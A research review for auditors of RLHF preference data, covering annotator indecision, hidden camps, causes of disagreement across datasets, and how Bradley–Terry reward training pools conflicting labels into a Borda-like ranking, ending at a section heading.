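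An "I cannot say" option directly measures the share of annotators with no real preference, but it doesn't distinguish annotators whose preferences change from those in opposing camps with fixed preferences. Offering this option and also asking the same annotators the same question more than once identifies the shares of all three groups.

These results depend on two assumptions about how people answer. The repeat design assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given her leaning. If she remembers her first answer and sticks to it, her wavering will look like a firm preference, so the repeat should come after a delay and among other questions. The calculation also assumes that guesses are fair. If guesses have an unknown bias, forced choices don't even reveal which response people prefer on average. In an extreme case, 30% of annotators prefer B, and the other 70% have no preference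 but click A because it appears first. A then gets 70% of the labels, although nobody prefers it. Randomising the order of the responses removes this bias, but not a habit of guessing the longer one.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated data, so it matters whether real people have trouble deciding. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, examined interviews in which 20 participants each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. They looked for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, hedging or saying the choice was hard. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign, eight of them on two or more choices. Kidney allocation is harder than most chatbot questions, so indecision may be much less common in ordinary labeling.

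Flanigan and Si then simulated the effect of forcing undecided people to answer. Their simulated people weighed five features of each option, and a learner tried to recover the weights. When undecided people tossed a coin, followed their single strongest priority, or favoured the option most like themselves, the error in the recovered weights reached 14% to 24% of the maximum. Choices based on those weights still had an average loss of at most 2.6% compared with the best available, but the worst-case loss was 17% to 39%. Good average performance is therefore weak evidence that a reward model accurately represents the annotators' priorities, which an auditor is trying to recover.

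Reports of indecision were also informative. In one setting with a moderate amount of indecision, a learner that used them had an error of 0.014 after 100 questions, on a scale from 0 to 2. A learner that received only forced answers, from people who behaved exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, had an error of 0.16. A learner that discarded the undecided answers did worst, with an error of 0.34. "I cannot say" indicates that the considerations on each side are nearly balanced, or that none of them matters much, and either fact helps to estimate the weights. Real people might overuse the option to save effort, which the simulation didn't include.

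When labelers have only one button for undecided answers, those who find two responses equally good cannot be distinguished from those who are torn between them. Separating the two groups barely improved the simulated learner, but it is still useful to an auditor, because someone torn between a parent's independence and a family's duty holds both values, while someone who finds the responses equally good may hold neither.

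### Camps that pairs cannot show

Some facts about a group of annotators appear only when people consider three or more responses together. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three options. For the care question, these might be an answer that stresses independence, one that stresses duty, and one that suggests a trial month in the home. In a scattered population, all six rankings are equally common. In a divided population, half rank independence first, the trial month second and duty last, and the other half rank them in the reverse order.

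Every pairwise comparison splits 50/50 in both populations, so a Bradley–Terry model would give all three answers the same score. But if people choose their favourite of the three, each answer gets a third of the votes in the scattered population, while in the divided population independence and duty get half each and the trial month gets none. The trial month is everyone's second choice in the divided population, which a developer looking for an acceptable compromise would want to know.

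The variance of an answer's rank is one way to measure how much it divides people. For an answer X compared with Y and Z, let p(XY) and p(XZ) be the shares who prefer X to each, and t the share who put X first of the three. Ouaguenouni and colleagues derive a general formula, which for three answers is:

variance of X's rank = p(XY)(1 − p(XY)) + p(XZ)(1 − p(XZ)) + 2(t − p(XY) × p(XZ))

When both pairwise shares are one half, the variance reduces to 2t. In the scattered population, it is 2/3 for every answer. In the divided population, it is 1 for independence and duty, and 0 for the trial month. Only t differs between the populations, and it can't be calculated from pairwise percentages, however many are collected. Data on triples aren't always enough either, because for any set size, there are populations that match on all sets up to that size but differ on sets with one more option.

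An auditor can avoid asking about triples by assuming that preferences have a certain structure, but the assumption may then determine whether the auditor finds camps. Ouaguenouni and colleagues show that pairs are enough under either of two standard assumptions. One is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry scores to whole rankings. The other is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a known line and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. If every pair splits 50/50, the Plackett–Luce model implies that each answer is the favourite of a third of people, as in the scattered population. If the trial month lies between independence and duty, single-peakedness implies from the same splits that nobody puts it first, as in the divided population.

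Finding someone's favourite of three answers takes only two comparisons, one between two of the answers and one between the winner and the third. Recruiting enough people is harder. The paper's formula gives a cautious estimate that about 960 people would be enough to measure the three first-choice shares to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Covering every triple among ten answers would take about 230,000 people. Collecting full rankings would require fewer people but more work from each. An auditor can realistically do this only for a few prompts where a hidden split would matter.

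### Values about the whole pattern of answers

An annotator may also care about how a model's answers relate to one another. She might want a chatbot to give sons and daughters the same advice about frail parents. Suppose two prompts differ only in whether a son or a daughter is writing, and she sees only the daughter's, with one response that stresses independence and another that stresses duty. Equal treatment favours whichever response matches the advice the model gives sons. Since she doesn't know what that advice is, her wish for equal treatment gives her no reason to pick either response, no matter how strongly she holds it.

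Flanigan and Si prove a general version of this. Suppose a value favours one response under half of the possible patterns of behaviour elsewhere and the other response under the remaining half, always by the same amount. Then removing that value from a person's values changes only how noisy her predicted choices seem. No method can recover the value's weight from single comparisons, even if the auditor suspects that the value is there.

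The resulting errors can be large. In one example, a rule must give each of two goods to person *a* or *b*. Suppose someone puts 90% of the weight on equal shares and 10% on favouring *a*, who is a relative. Her single comparisons reveal only the favouritism, so a system that learns from them gives *a* both goods. By her own values, that outcome scores 0.1, while one good each would score 0.95. In another example, a person wants *a* to receive slightly more than half of the goods. She favours *a* in each separate comparison, so the system again learns to give *a* everything.

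The proof assumes that people give equal weight to every possibility for what the model does elsewhere, but real annotators may have a definite expectation. An annotator who believes that chatbots usually pressure daughters into caring would choose independence for the daughter, so her wish for fairness would affect her labels. But an auditor would probably mistake this effect for a premise about the autonomy of parents.

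An auditor can detect such a value by showing the son's and daughter's conversations side by side and asking which pair of answers is better. Flanigan and Si suggest first asking people to state their priorities, then using those priorities to interpret their comparisons. A stated priority, like a written reason for a choice, is only a hypothesis, but paired conversations can test it.

### What data to collect

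The table matches questions that an auditor might ask with data that could help to answer them.

| Question | Data to collect | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which response do labels favour? | Forced choices, with the order on screen randomised | Why people chose it, and how much they care |
| Do annotators differ persistently? | The same pair shown to two annotators, and again to one of them after a delay | Whether they differ about values, facts or the task |
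| Do annotators have a preference at all? | Separate options for "equally good" and "I cannot decide" | Whether some people use them to save effort |
| Are there opposed camps? | First choices or rankings among three or more responses | Patterns that only larger sets would show |
| Do people want consistency across users? | Matched conversations shown side by side | Whether people would accept what consistency costs |
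| Is a choice a value or a mistake? | New labels after more time, better sources or a factual correction | Whether those conditions bring out what people really value |

An auditor can find out whether disagreement persists by relabeling a sample of the dataset. The identity for repeat questions holds for each pair, so it also holds for averages over many pairs. An auditor could take 500 pairs, get labels from two annotators on each, and ask one of the two again a few weeks later. If the average disagreement rates were like the guessers' 42% and 30%, the 12-point gap would have a standard error of about three points. A gap that size would show that some of the disagreement is persistent, but not on which pairs. Checking a particular pair would take about a hundred repeats of that pair.

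For an old dataset whose annotators are no longer available, records of who gave each label can partly replace repeat labels. If one person judged several similar pairs, her consistency across them is evidence about her leaning, assuming she saw them as raising the same issue. Without such records, the auditor can still report the possible share of guesses, which for a 70% vote is anywhere from zero to 60%.

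## Telling value disagreement from noise among annotators

Developers who collect several labels for the same pair usually keep the majority's choice and treat the dissenting labels as noise. The original public release of HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset, left out pairs with high disagreement entirely. An auditor needs the individual labels because a split vote can come from careless clicking, an unclear prompt or a real difference over what matters, and the majority's choice alone shows none of these.

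In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and a second dataset, MultiPref. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and marked a slight preference, a significant preference or a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers counted a one-point gap as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator's preference was slight or a tie. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did. Some annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

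### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they agreed on how to use it. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below don't add up to 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
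|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Four causes: safety, the model's capabilities, complying or refusing, and how to refuse | 4–20% each | 0–4% each |
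| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model described itself as robust and scalable, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Another prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators had to choose between 356 words of considerations and 53 words saying that it depends on the person.

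Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, and conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste and not annotator error. Their evidence for individual taste is stronger than their evidence against annotator error. They inferred causes by reading the prompts and responses, which shows that annotators had a sensible reason to disagree but not that they disagreed for that reason. Their list of causes also omits annotator carelessness. The "errors" class covers mistakes in a response, which one annotator may spot and another miss. The three coders agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6 in each dataset, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

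Few of these disagreements look like disputes about values in the ordinary sense. The clearest candidates are disagreements over refusals, such as whether a model should answer someone who asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. These were fairly common in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from a collection about harmful requests, and rare in HelpSteer2. The share of disagreement that concerns values therefore depends heavily on what the prompts are about, so the share in one dataset is weak evidence about the share in another.

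### How reward models score a split vote

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, on either majority votes or all the individual labels. On 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, both versions favoured one response about as decisively when annotators diverged as when they agreed. In principle, training on every label should instead produce a small difference in scores for a contested pair and a large one for a unanimous pair.

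The researchers also tested whether a small score difference signals strong disagreement. They compared strongly contested pairs with other pairs and measured how often the contested pair had the smaller difference. The rate was 44% to 49% for the Bradley–Terry models, and 40% and 49% for two large public reward models on MultiPref, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor therefore can't use a narrow score difference to find disputes. A likely reason is that the model learns what wins on average, perhaps detail or tidy headings, and rewards it even on prompts where readers are divided about it.

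A modified reward model does somewhat better. It gives each response an average score and a spread, and flags a pair when the averages are close relative to the spreads. It picked out the contested pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the standard models. A variant that predicted the full range of HelpSteer2's five-point scores reached 65%. Such a model could help an auditor decide which pairs to send back for more labels, but it is much too inaccurate to classify any single pair.

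AI feedback hides disagreement in a similar way. A language model judge picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators diverged, almost the same rate as on pairs where they agreed. When annotators diverged and one response complied with a request while the other refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

### Following one annotator across many pairs

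With anonymous labels, an auditor can't tell whether annotators consistently disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent, so the auditor needs records of who gave each label. HH-RLHF doesn't include these records. Movva and colleagues used Community Alignment to find which preferences vary most between people, because it identifies who gave each label and its median annotator made 67 comparisons.

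Their method is a random-slopes regression. For one feature at a time, such as writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, it models each annotator's choices as:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + bz + gd)))

Here z measures how much more strongly response A shows the feature than B does, d is the difference in length, and c and g are constants. Each annotator has her own slope b, which is positive if she tends to choose responses with the feature and negative if she tends to avoid them. The method treats these slopes as draws from a bell curve, whose mean gives the typical preference and whose standard deviation measures how much annotators differ.

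Estimated slopes would differ even if all annotators had identical preferences, because each person labelled a limited number of pairs. The researchers therefore fitted a separate regression for each annotator, which gives a slope and its standard error, and then estimated how much the slopes vary beyond what those errors would produce. The true variance is roughly the observed variance minus the average squared standard error. If the estimated slopes had a standard deviation of 0.5 and a typical standard error of 0.3, the true variance would be 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, and the true standard deviation would be 0.4.

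Annotators' slopes varied most on these five features. The last column gives the share of annotators, calculated from the bell curve, whose slope has the opposite sign to the mean.

| Feature of the response | Mean slope | Standard deviation | Opposed to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a bulleted list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Drafts in plain prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
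| Practical suggestions, without ethical or systemic critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

Annotators differed much more over paragraphs versus lists than over the other features. On average they strongly favoured lists, so a majority vote would give lists to everyone, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. The rounded figures give a similar 19%. The estimate assumes that annotators' slopes follow a bell curve and does not come from counting annotators. An annotator one standard deviation above the mean has a slope of 0.05 and is practically indifferent, while one the same distance below has a slope of −0.79. For the latter, moving a response one standard deviation towards paragraphs more than halves the odds that she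 chooses it.

The largest persistent disagreement among annotators is about layout, even though the dataset was built to capture values and its responses differ mainly in content. But annotators differ in more than taste, since three of the next four features bear on values and their small differences add up. Squaring the standard deviations gives a variance of 0.18 for layout and a total of 0.14 for the three value-laden features. That total is only a rough guide because it assumes the features don't overlap, and they probably do, since a response about sustainability may also contain systemic critique.

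The ranking of 31 features by variability is reasonably stable. When the researchers randomly split annotators who had each given at least 200 labels into two halves, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.77. But a stable slope does not necessarily reflect a value, since an annotator who skims may choose responses with lists every time.

Evidence from another task also suggests that much disagreement is stable. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, used about 35,000 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral themes such as fairness or loyalty, and tested how well models could predict an individual's labels on tweets not used in training. A model without information about who was labelling scored 62.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed themes and false alarms. Adjusting for how freely each annotator used each label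 raised the score to 66.8, and modelling each annotator more fully raised it to 72.8. Pure noise would not have been predictable, but some of the gain came from habits in using labels, such as a low threshold for calling something unfair, which two people with the same morals might not share. The annotators were also labelling what a tweet expressed, not choosing between AI responses.

### Country, politics and other traits

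The evidence is mixed on whether persistent disagreement follows group lines. If it did, an auditor could describe it with a few demographic labels. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Community Alignment, reports a separate survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts such as "Help me talk to my mom." The answers varied along two dimensions that distinguish countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy.

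Preferences varied widely within every country, but neither dimension explained differences between countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suspect that their prompts were too ordinary to reveal such differences. The World Values Survey covers God, abortion and national pride, while their prompts included questions like "Who were the Normans?" An auditor shouldn't assume that a country's well-known positions on moral questions predict what its people want from a chatbot.

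The variation within countries is harder to interpret than the sample size suggests. Each participant saw 20 prompts, with about seven on each of these two dimensions. The main analysis dropped every case in which a participant chose the default answer from a Llama model, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. That leaves a typical American with about three scored choices per dimension. Each choice counts as 0, 0.5 or 1, so random choices alone would spread people's average scores widely around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. The survey therefore can't show on its own how much of the variation reflects lasting differences between people. The similarity between countries is more secure, because each country's results come from about 3,000 people.

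Annotators' traits predict some preferences in the Community Alignment labels. Movva and colleagues tested whether a feature's slope differed between groups, correcting for the number of features they tried. Political leaning was related to preferences about spiritual reflections, sustainability and community, while the preference for paragraphs or lists varied with age, gender and education. Country was related to preferences on five features, including advice that favours traditional, cautious choices that respect authority. Since the researchers removed all non-English conversations, the differences by country are probably mostly between Americans and Indians. The p-values the researchers report are evidence that the differences aren't due to chance, but don't measure how large they are.

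Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in more contentious conversations. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, they recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to language models and rate the answers. Participants' identity had some influence on what they asked about. With the type of conversation held constant, 11% of the links tested between traits and topics were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. For example, people in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. Model rankings also changed by region. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and a Llama model of the same size fell seven in Asia. But the order of the top ten also changed considerably between random samples of 100 people, so some of these regional shifts may be noise.

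Kirk and colleagues found that differences between individuals in PRISM also persisted across clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. But each person rated freshly generated answers, so some of the difference may come from the answers. Surface features such as length, line breaks and refusals explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The other 94% includes the quality of the answers and how each person used the scale, as well as any differences in values.

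None of these results gives the share of individual variation that groups leave unexplained, but an auditor with annotator identities can estimate it by refitting the random-slopes regression with a separate mean for each group and seeing how far the standard deviation falls. If allowing for politics reduced the standard deviation for sustainability from 0.22 to 0.20, politics would explain about 17% of the variance in that preference and leave 83% within political groups. In the literature that Ren and colleagues review, models that use information about annotators tend to improve by learning individual behaviour, not shared demographic patterns, which suggests that the remainder will often be large. A panel balanced by age, gender and country may therefore still miss much of the disagreement that matters.

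### Fatigue, strain and mood

A stable slope could also reflect the conditions in which someone worked. An annotator who gave all her labels during one exhausting fortnight would appear to have settled tastes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call a sustained change in an annotator's attention or emotions during the work a "rater state shift". They argue that it could bias the labels in ways that pooling does not remove.

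Their argument starts from the premise that the probability of preferring an answer depends on the annotator's state. The labels show only the average across those states. Random effects of good and bad days cancel as labels accumulate, but a common state that consistently pushes choices one way will skew the average. Suppose annotators choose the more soothing of two answers 50% of the time when rested and 70% when under strain, and give 40% of their labels under strain. The pooled figure will settle at 58% however many labels the developer buys. Checks on agreement between annotators may miss this, because people who work under the same conditions may shift in the same direction.

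Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no measurements of annotators. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from preference ranking. Workers may move between these tasks, so strain could carry over, but that is a conjecture. They also propose auditing the output of public models for a particular emotional style. Finding that style would not establish that tired or distressed annotators caused it, and they draw no conclusions about how any particular model was trained.

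A more direct test would use the labels to check whether each annotator's slope changes with hours worked or time of day. Many datasets record when each label was given, but the auditor would also need annotator identities. If pairs arrive in random order and annotators' preference for lists grows through every shift, at least part of that preference is an effect of the shift. Records of workload, breaks and earlier assignments would also help, but usually only the developer or its labelling contractor could supply them.

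### Deciding how to treat a contested pair

Suppose ten annotators split six to four over whether the frail father should stay at home. The auditor can treat the split as noise, clarify the question and ask again, or record a difference in values. Before choosing, it makes sense to remove labels from inattentive annotators. For Community Alignment, the researchers planted tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt, and they removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed quality checks. Such tests catch people who don't read at all, but they miss those who read hastily.

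An auditor should treat the disagreement as noise if the remaining annotators often reverse their labels when they see the pair again and show no consistent leaning on similar pairs. Averaging their labels then loses little. The auditor needs this kind of evidence because, if a real dispute is labeled noise, the model learns the majority's view.

Annotators who stick to their answers may still have imagined different situations. The daughter's message doesn't say whether her father understands the risk of a fall or what he wants. Four annotators may have imagined a man with dementia and six a man who is only unsteady. The auditor can write both versions of the prompt and collect new labels. If nearly everyone chooses independence for the lucid father and protection for the confused one, the original split came from missing facts, and a good model should probably ask about them. AI judges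 may not reward asking, though. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a language model score responses to ambiguous prompts, it gave answers that covered several readings an average of 8.5 out of 10, and requests for clarification 6.9.

The audit should record a disagreement as a difference in values if it persists after clarification and the same people take the same side across differently worded cases. The entry should state both premises, how many annotators held each, and which groups, if any, they came from. It should also say whether the responses were matched for length and format, since annotators may otherwise be choosing a response for its bullet points. Persistent layout preferences should be recorded under a separate heading so that readers don't mistake them for moral disagreements. If an old dataset has no annotator identities and new labels can't be collected, the auditor should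 record the pair as unresolved and include the vote.

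## What the pooling rule assumes about whose preferences count

An auditor can record a contested pair as a difference in values and leave it unresolved, but a developer training a reward model has to turn conflicting labels into a single ranking, because the model gives each response one score. The usual way of doing this adds a value premise that no annotator stated.

### How training ranks the responses

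Suppose a developer generates three answers to the care question. Answer *a* stresses the father's independence, *b* suggests a trial month in the home, and *c* stresses the family's duty to protect him. Sixty percent of annotators rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, and 40% rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. A majority prefers *a* to each of the others, but if annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the reward model will give *b* the highest score.

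*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the general result behind this example. When people with different preferences label the same responses, Bradley–Terry training ranks the responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average rate at which it beats the others. Here *a* beats each rival 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. Answer *b* beats *a* only 40% of the time but beats *c* every time, for an average of 70%. Answer *c* averages 20%.

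The proof assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can give each response any score. When the loss is at its minimum, a slight change to one response's score no longer reduces it. Working out this condition for a response x gives:

average predicted win rate of x = average actual win rate of x

The predicted win rates come from the Bradley–Terry formula. If a comparison of x with itself counts as half a win on both sides of the equation, every response faces the same list of opponents, so its average predicted win rate depends only on its own score and rises with it. A response with a higher actual average must therefore have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and notes that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. All three assumed that a single set of scores had produced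 all the choices.

Fitting the model to the example shows what happens when that assumption is false:

| Answer | Actual win rates | Predicted win rates | Average of either | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, independence | 60% against *b*, 60% against *c* | 42% against *b*, 78% against *c* | 60% | 1.24 |
| *b*, trial month | 40% against *a*, 100% against *c* | 58% against *a*, 82% against *c* | 70% | 1.55 |
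| *c*, duty | 40% against *a*, 0% against *b* | 22% against *a*, 18% against *b* | 20% | 0 |

The averages match exactly, but the individual predictions don't. The model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer the trial month to independence, when only 40% do. Reinforcement learning then enlarges the error, because with a penalty weight of 0.1, the score difference of about 0.3 multiplies the odds of *b* over *a* by about 21.

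Pooling adds the premise, roughly, that an answer's success against the whole field of generated answers matters more than whether a majority prefers it to each rival. In this example, *a* would need to be the favourite of more than two thirds of annotators to win. Some people, but not all, will find the premise attractive because nobody ranks the trial month last, while 40% rank independence last. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example, in which three people out of five like blue best but the Borda count selects red, and calls the result counterintuitive.

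Small decisions about data processing can replace this premise with another. If the developer first reduces each pair to its majority vote, as many do, *a* beats both rivals and gets the highest score. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the developer trained on individual labels or majority votes, because the same annotators can produce a different winner from each.

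### The effect of the other responses

If the developer removes *c* from the example, *a* beats *b* by 60% to 40% and gets the higher score, even though *c* was nobody's first choice and nobody has changed their mind about *a* and *b*. The result depends on which responses the developer happened to generate.

The winner also depends on how often each response appears in the pool. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair at random from a pool in which *a* and *b* are equally common. The trial month wins if more than a fifth of the pool stresses duty, and independence wins if less than a fifth does. A language model that writes the duty answer in many slightly different ways could push duty's share over that threshold. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives a response less weight the more similar responses there are, so that a new paraphrase hardly changes the scores,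 but someone still has to decide which responses count as similar.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) estimated how often this might matter with real opinions. For 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, they inferred how much each political group valued each answer, then calculated Borda counts while varying how often the answers would appear in comparisons. The ranking could change in 306 questions (20%), and the top answer in 136 (9%). In half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the comparisons' probability from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking. These were survey options, not chatbot responses, and the inferred values depend on an assumed formula, but the problem does not seem to be confined to invented examples.

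Some dependence on other options is defensible. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) discusses a case in which a planner chooses between two outcomes for five children. Four prefer the first outcome, which gives them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth will die of an illness unless the planner chooses the second. Peitler and Schlag add other outcomes, such as ones in which a different child dies, because comparing them with the original two shows how much is at stake for each child, which the vote count does not show. By the same reasoning, the 40% who place the duty answer between the trial month and independence may care more about avoiding independence than the 60% care about getting it.

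This is a reason to let other options count if they help to measure what matters to people. Peitler and Schlag's rules use the strength of each person's preferences, on a scale from her worst option to her best, rather than just counting places in a ranking. The responses in a preference dataset are whatever a language model tends to write. Ten paraphrases of the duty answer would make the gap between the other two answers look wider without adding any information about how much anyone cares.

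### Strong and weak preferences

Pooling also affects how much weight a strong preference gets. Suppose there are only two answers, and 60% of annotators prefer *a* by 1 unit of benefit while 40% prefer *b* by 10. Choosing *a* gives an average benefit of 0.6, and choosing *b* gives 4. If annotators always pick the answer they prefer, 60% of the labels favour *a*, and the reward model scores *a* higher.

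Pooling would give a better result in this example if the annotators were less consistent. If each person chose according to her own Bradley–Terry model, those who prefer *a* by 1 unit would pick it 73% of the time, while those who prefer *b* by 10 units would almost always pick *b*. The share of labels for *a* would then be 44%, and *b* would win. Errors carry some information about how much people care, and a labelling process that makes people more consistent can remove it.

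Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, the American aid programme for low-income students. A minority might not be able to afford college without that information. Training on the pooled labels would teach the chatbot to mention the grants less. But they warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so the example doesn't show that the strongest preferences should always prevail.

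The Borda count and average benefit sometimes diverge because pooling favours an answer that few people love. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but the medium summary has the highest Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason chatbots can feel like "the safe average". That is plausible, but explicit safety training could produce the same impression.

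### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but that the reward model can't observe, such as who gave it or what instructions they had. They propose distributional preference learning, which replaces a response's single score with a range of possible scores. In one version the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and training uses:

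P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve like the logistic one. If people disagree sharply about a response, the model can give it a large σ. Another version predicts the probability of each of ten score levels.

The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, whose crowd workers judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. The prompts in the two parts differ so much that a reward model could infer from them which standard applied. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. They then used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response, and they counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher.

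| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both kinds of label | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten levels, both kinds, judged by average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, both kinds, judged by a pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range of scores did not help by itself, since the model's average scores favoured harmful responses more often than an ordinary reward model's did. The improvement came from judging each response by the bottom 1% of its range. A harmful response that is helpful by one standard and terrible by the other has a wide range, so it scores poorly. This method adds another premise, that a response should be judged by its worst plausible evaluation. That makes sense for instructions on cutting down a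 stop sign, but for the care question it could reject every answer that some group strongly dislikes.

An auditor can also use the method to look for hidden context. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, the text of the responses explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. The drop for the mixture is a useful warning sign, but the auditor needs a comparable dataset without the conflict to recognise it. The experiment also mixed two very different instructions, one of them applied partly by a language model. Ordinary disagreement is harder to detect, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues found with a similar model.

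### What annotator information adds

A developer who wants to maximise average benefit can't do so reliably with anonymous labels, however many there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an example. In one population, half the people value answer *b* 3 units above *a*, and the other half value it 1 unit below. In a second population, half value *b* 1 unit above *a*, and the other half value it 3 units below. If people always pick the answer they value more, both populations split their labels 50/50, but the average favours *b* in the first and *a* in the second. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to people who choose with some randomness, for any continuous formula that connects how much they value the answers to their choices.

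A little information about annotators helps. The difficulty is that the logistic curve flattens out, so once someone nearly always picks B, a still stronger preference for B hardly changes the percentages. The error this causes depends mainly on how much preferences vary between people. Shirali and colleagues show how to estimate that variance if each label comes with another label by the same person, even on a different pair. The developer doesn't need to know who the person is. Their correction adds the variance to the formula for predicted choices:

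P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) × V

In this formula, σ is the logistic function, σ″ is its second derivative, d is the average difference in scores, and V is the variance of that difference across people. In a simulation with three types of user, ordinary training favoured responses in the middle, while the corrected version favoured those with the highest average value. The correction is only an approximation, and the researchers tested it on an artificial problem with 40 possible responses.

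With unlimited data and a label from every type of user on every pair, a developer can recover the ranking by average score exactly by keeping only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose there are three equally common types. Two of them choose A over B 75% of the time, and the third chooses B 99% of the time. A gets 50.3% of the pooled labels, but B's average score is 0.8 higher because the third type's preference is so strong. All three types choose A in 0.56% of cases and B in 6.19%, a ratio of 11 to 1 in favour of B. The natural logarithm of 11 is 2.4, which is three times the average difference in scores.

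This method discards the other 93% of cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the language model directly on such labels cannot avoid discarding data if there are more than three types of user and the method is to find the right answer with unlimited data. They tested the approach on HH-RLHF prompts with three invented types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Reward models trained this way agreed with the true average in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. A developer who knows the types can waste less data by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores.

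### How far pooled training can fall short

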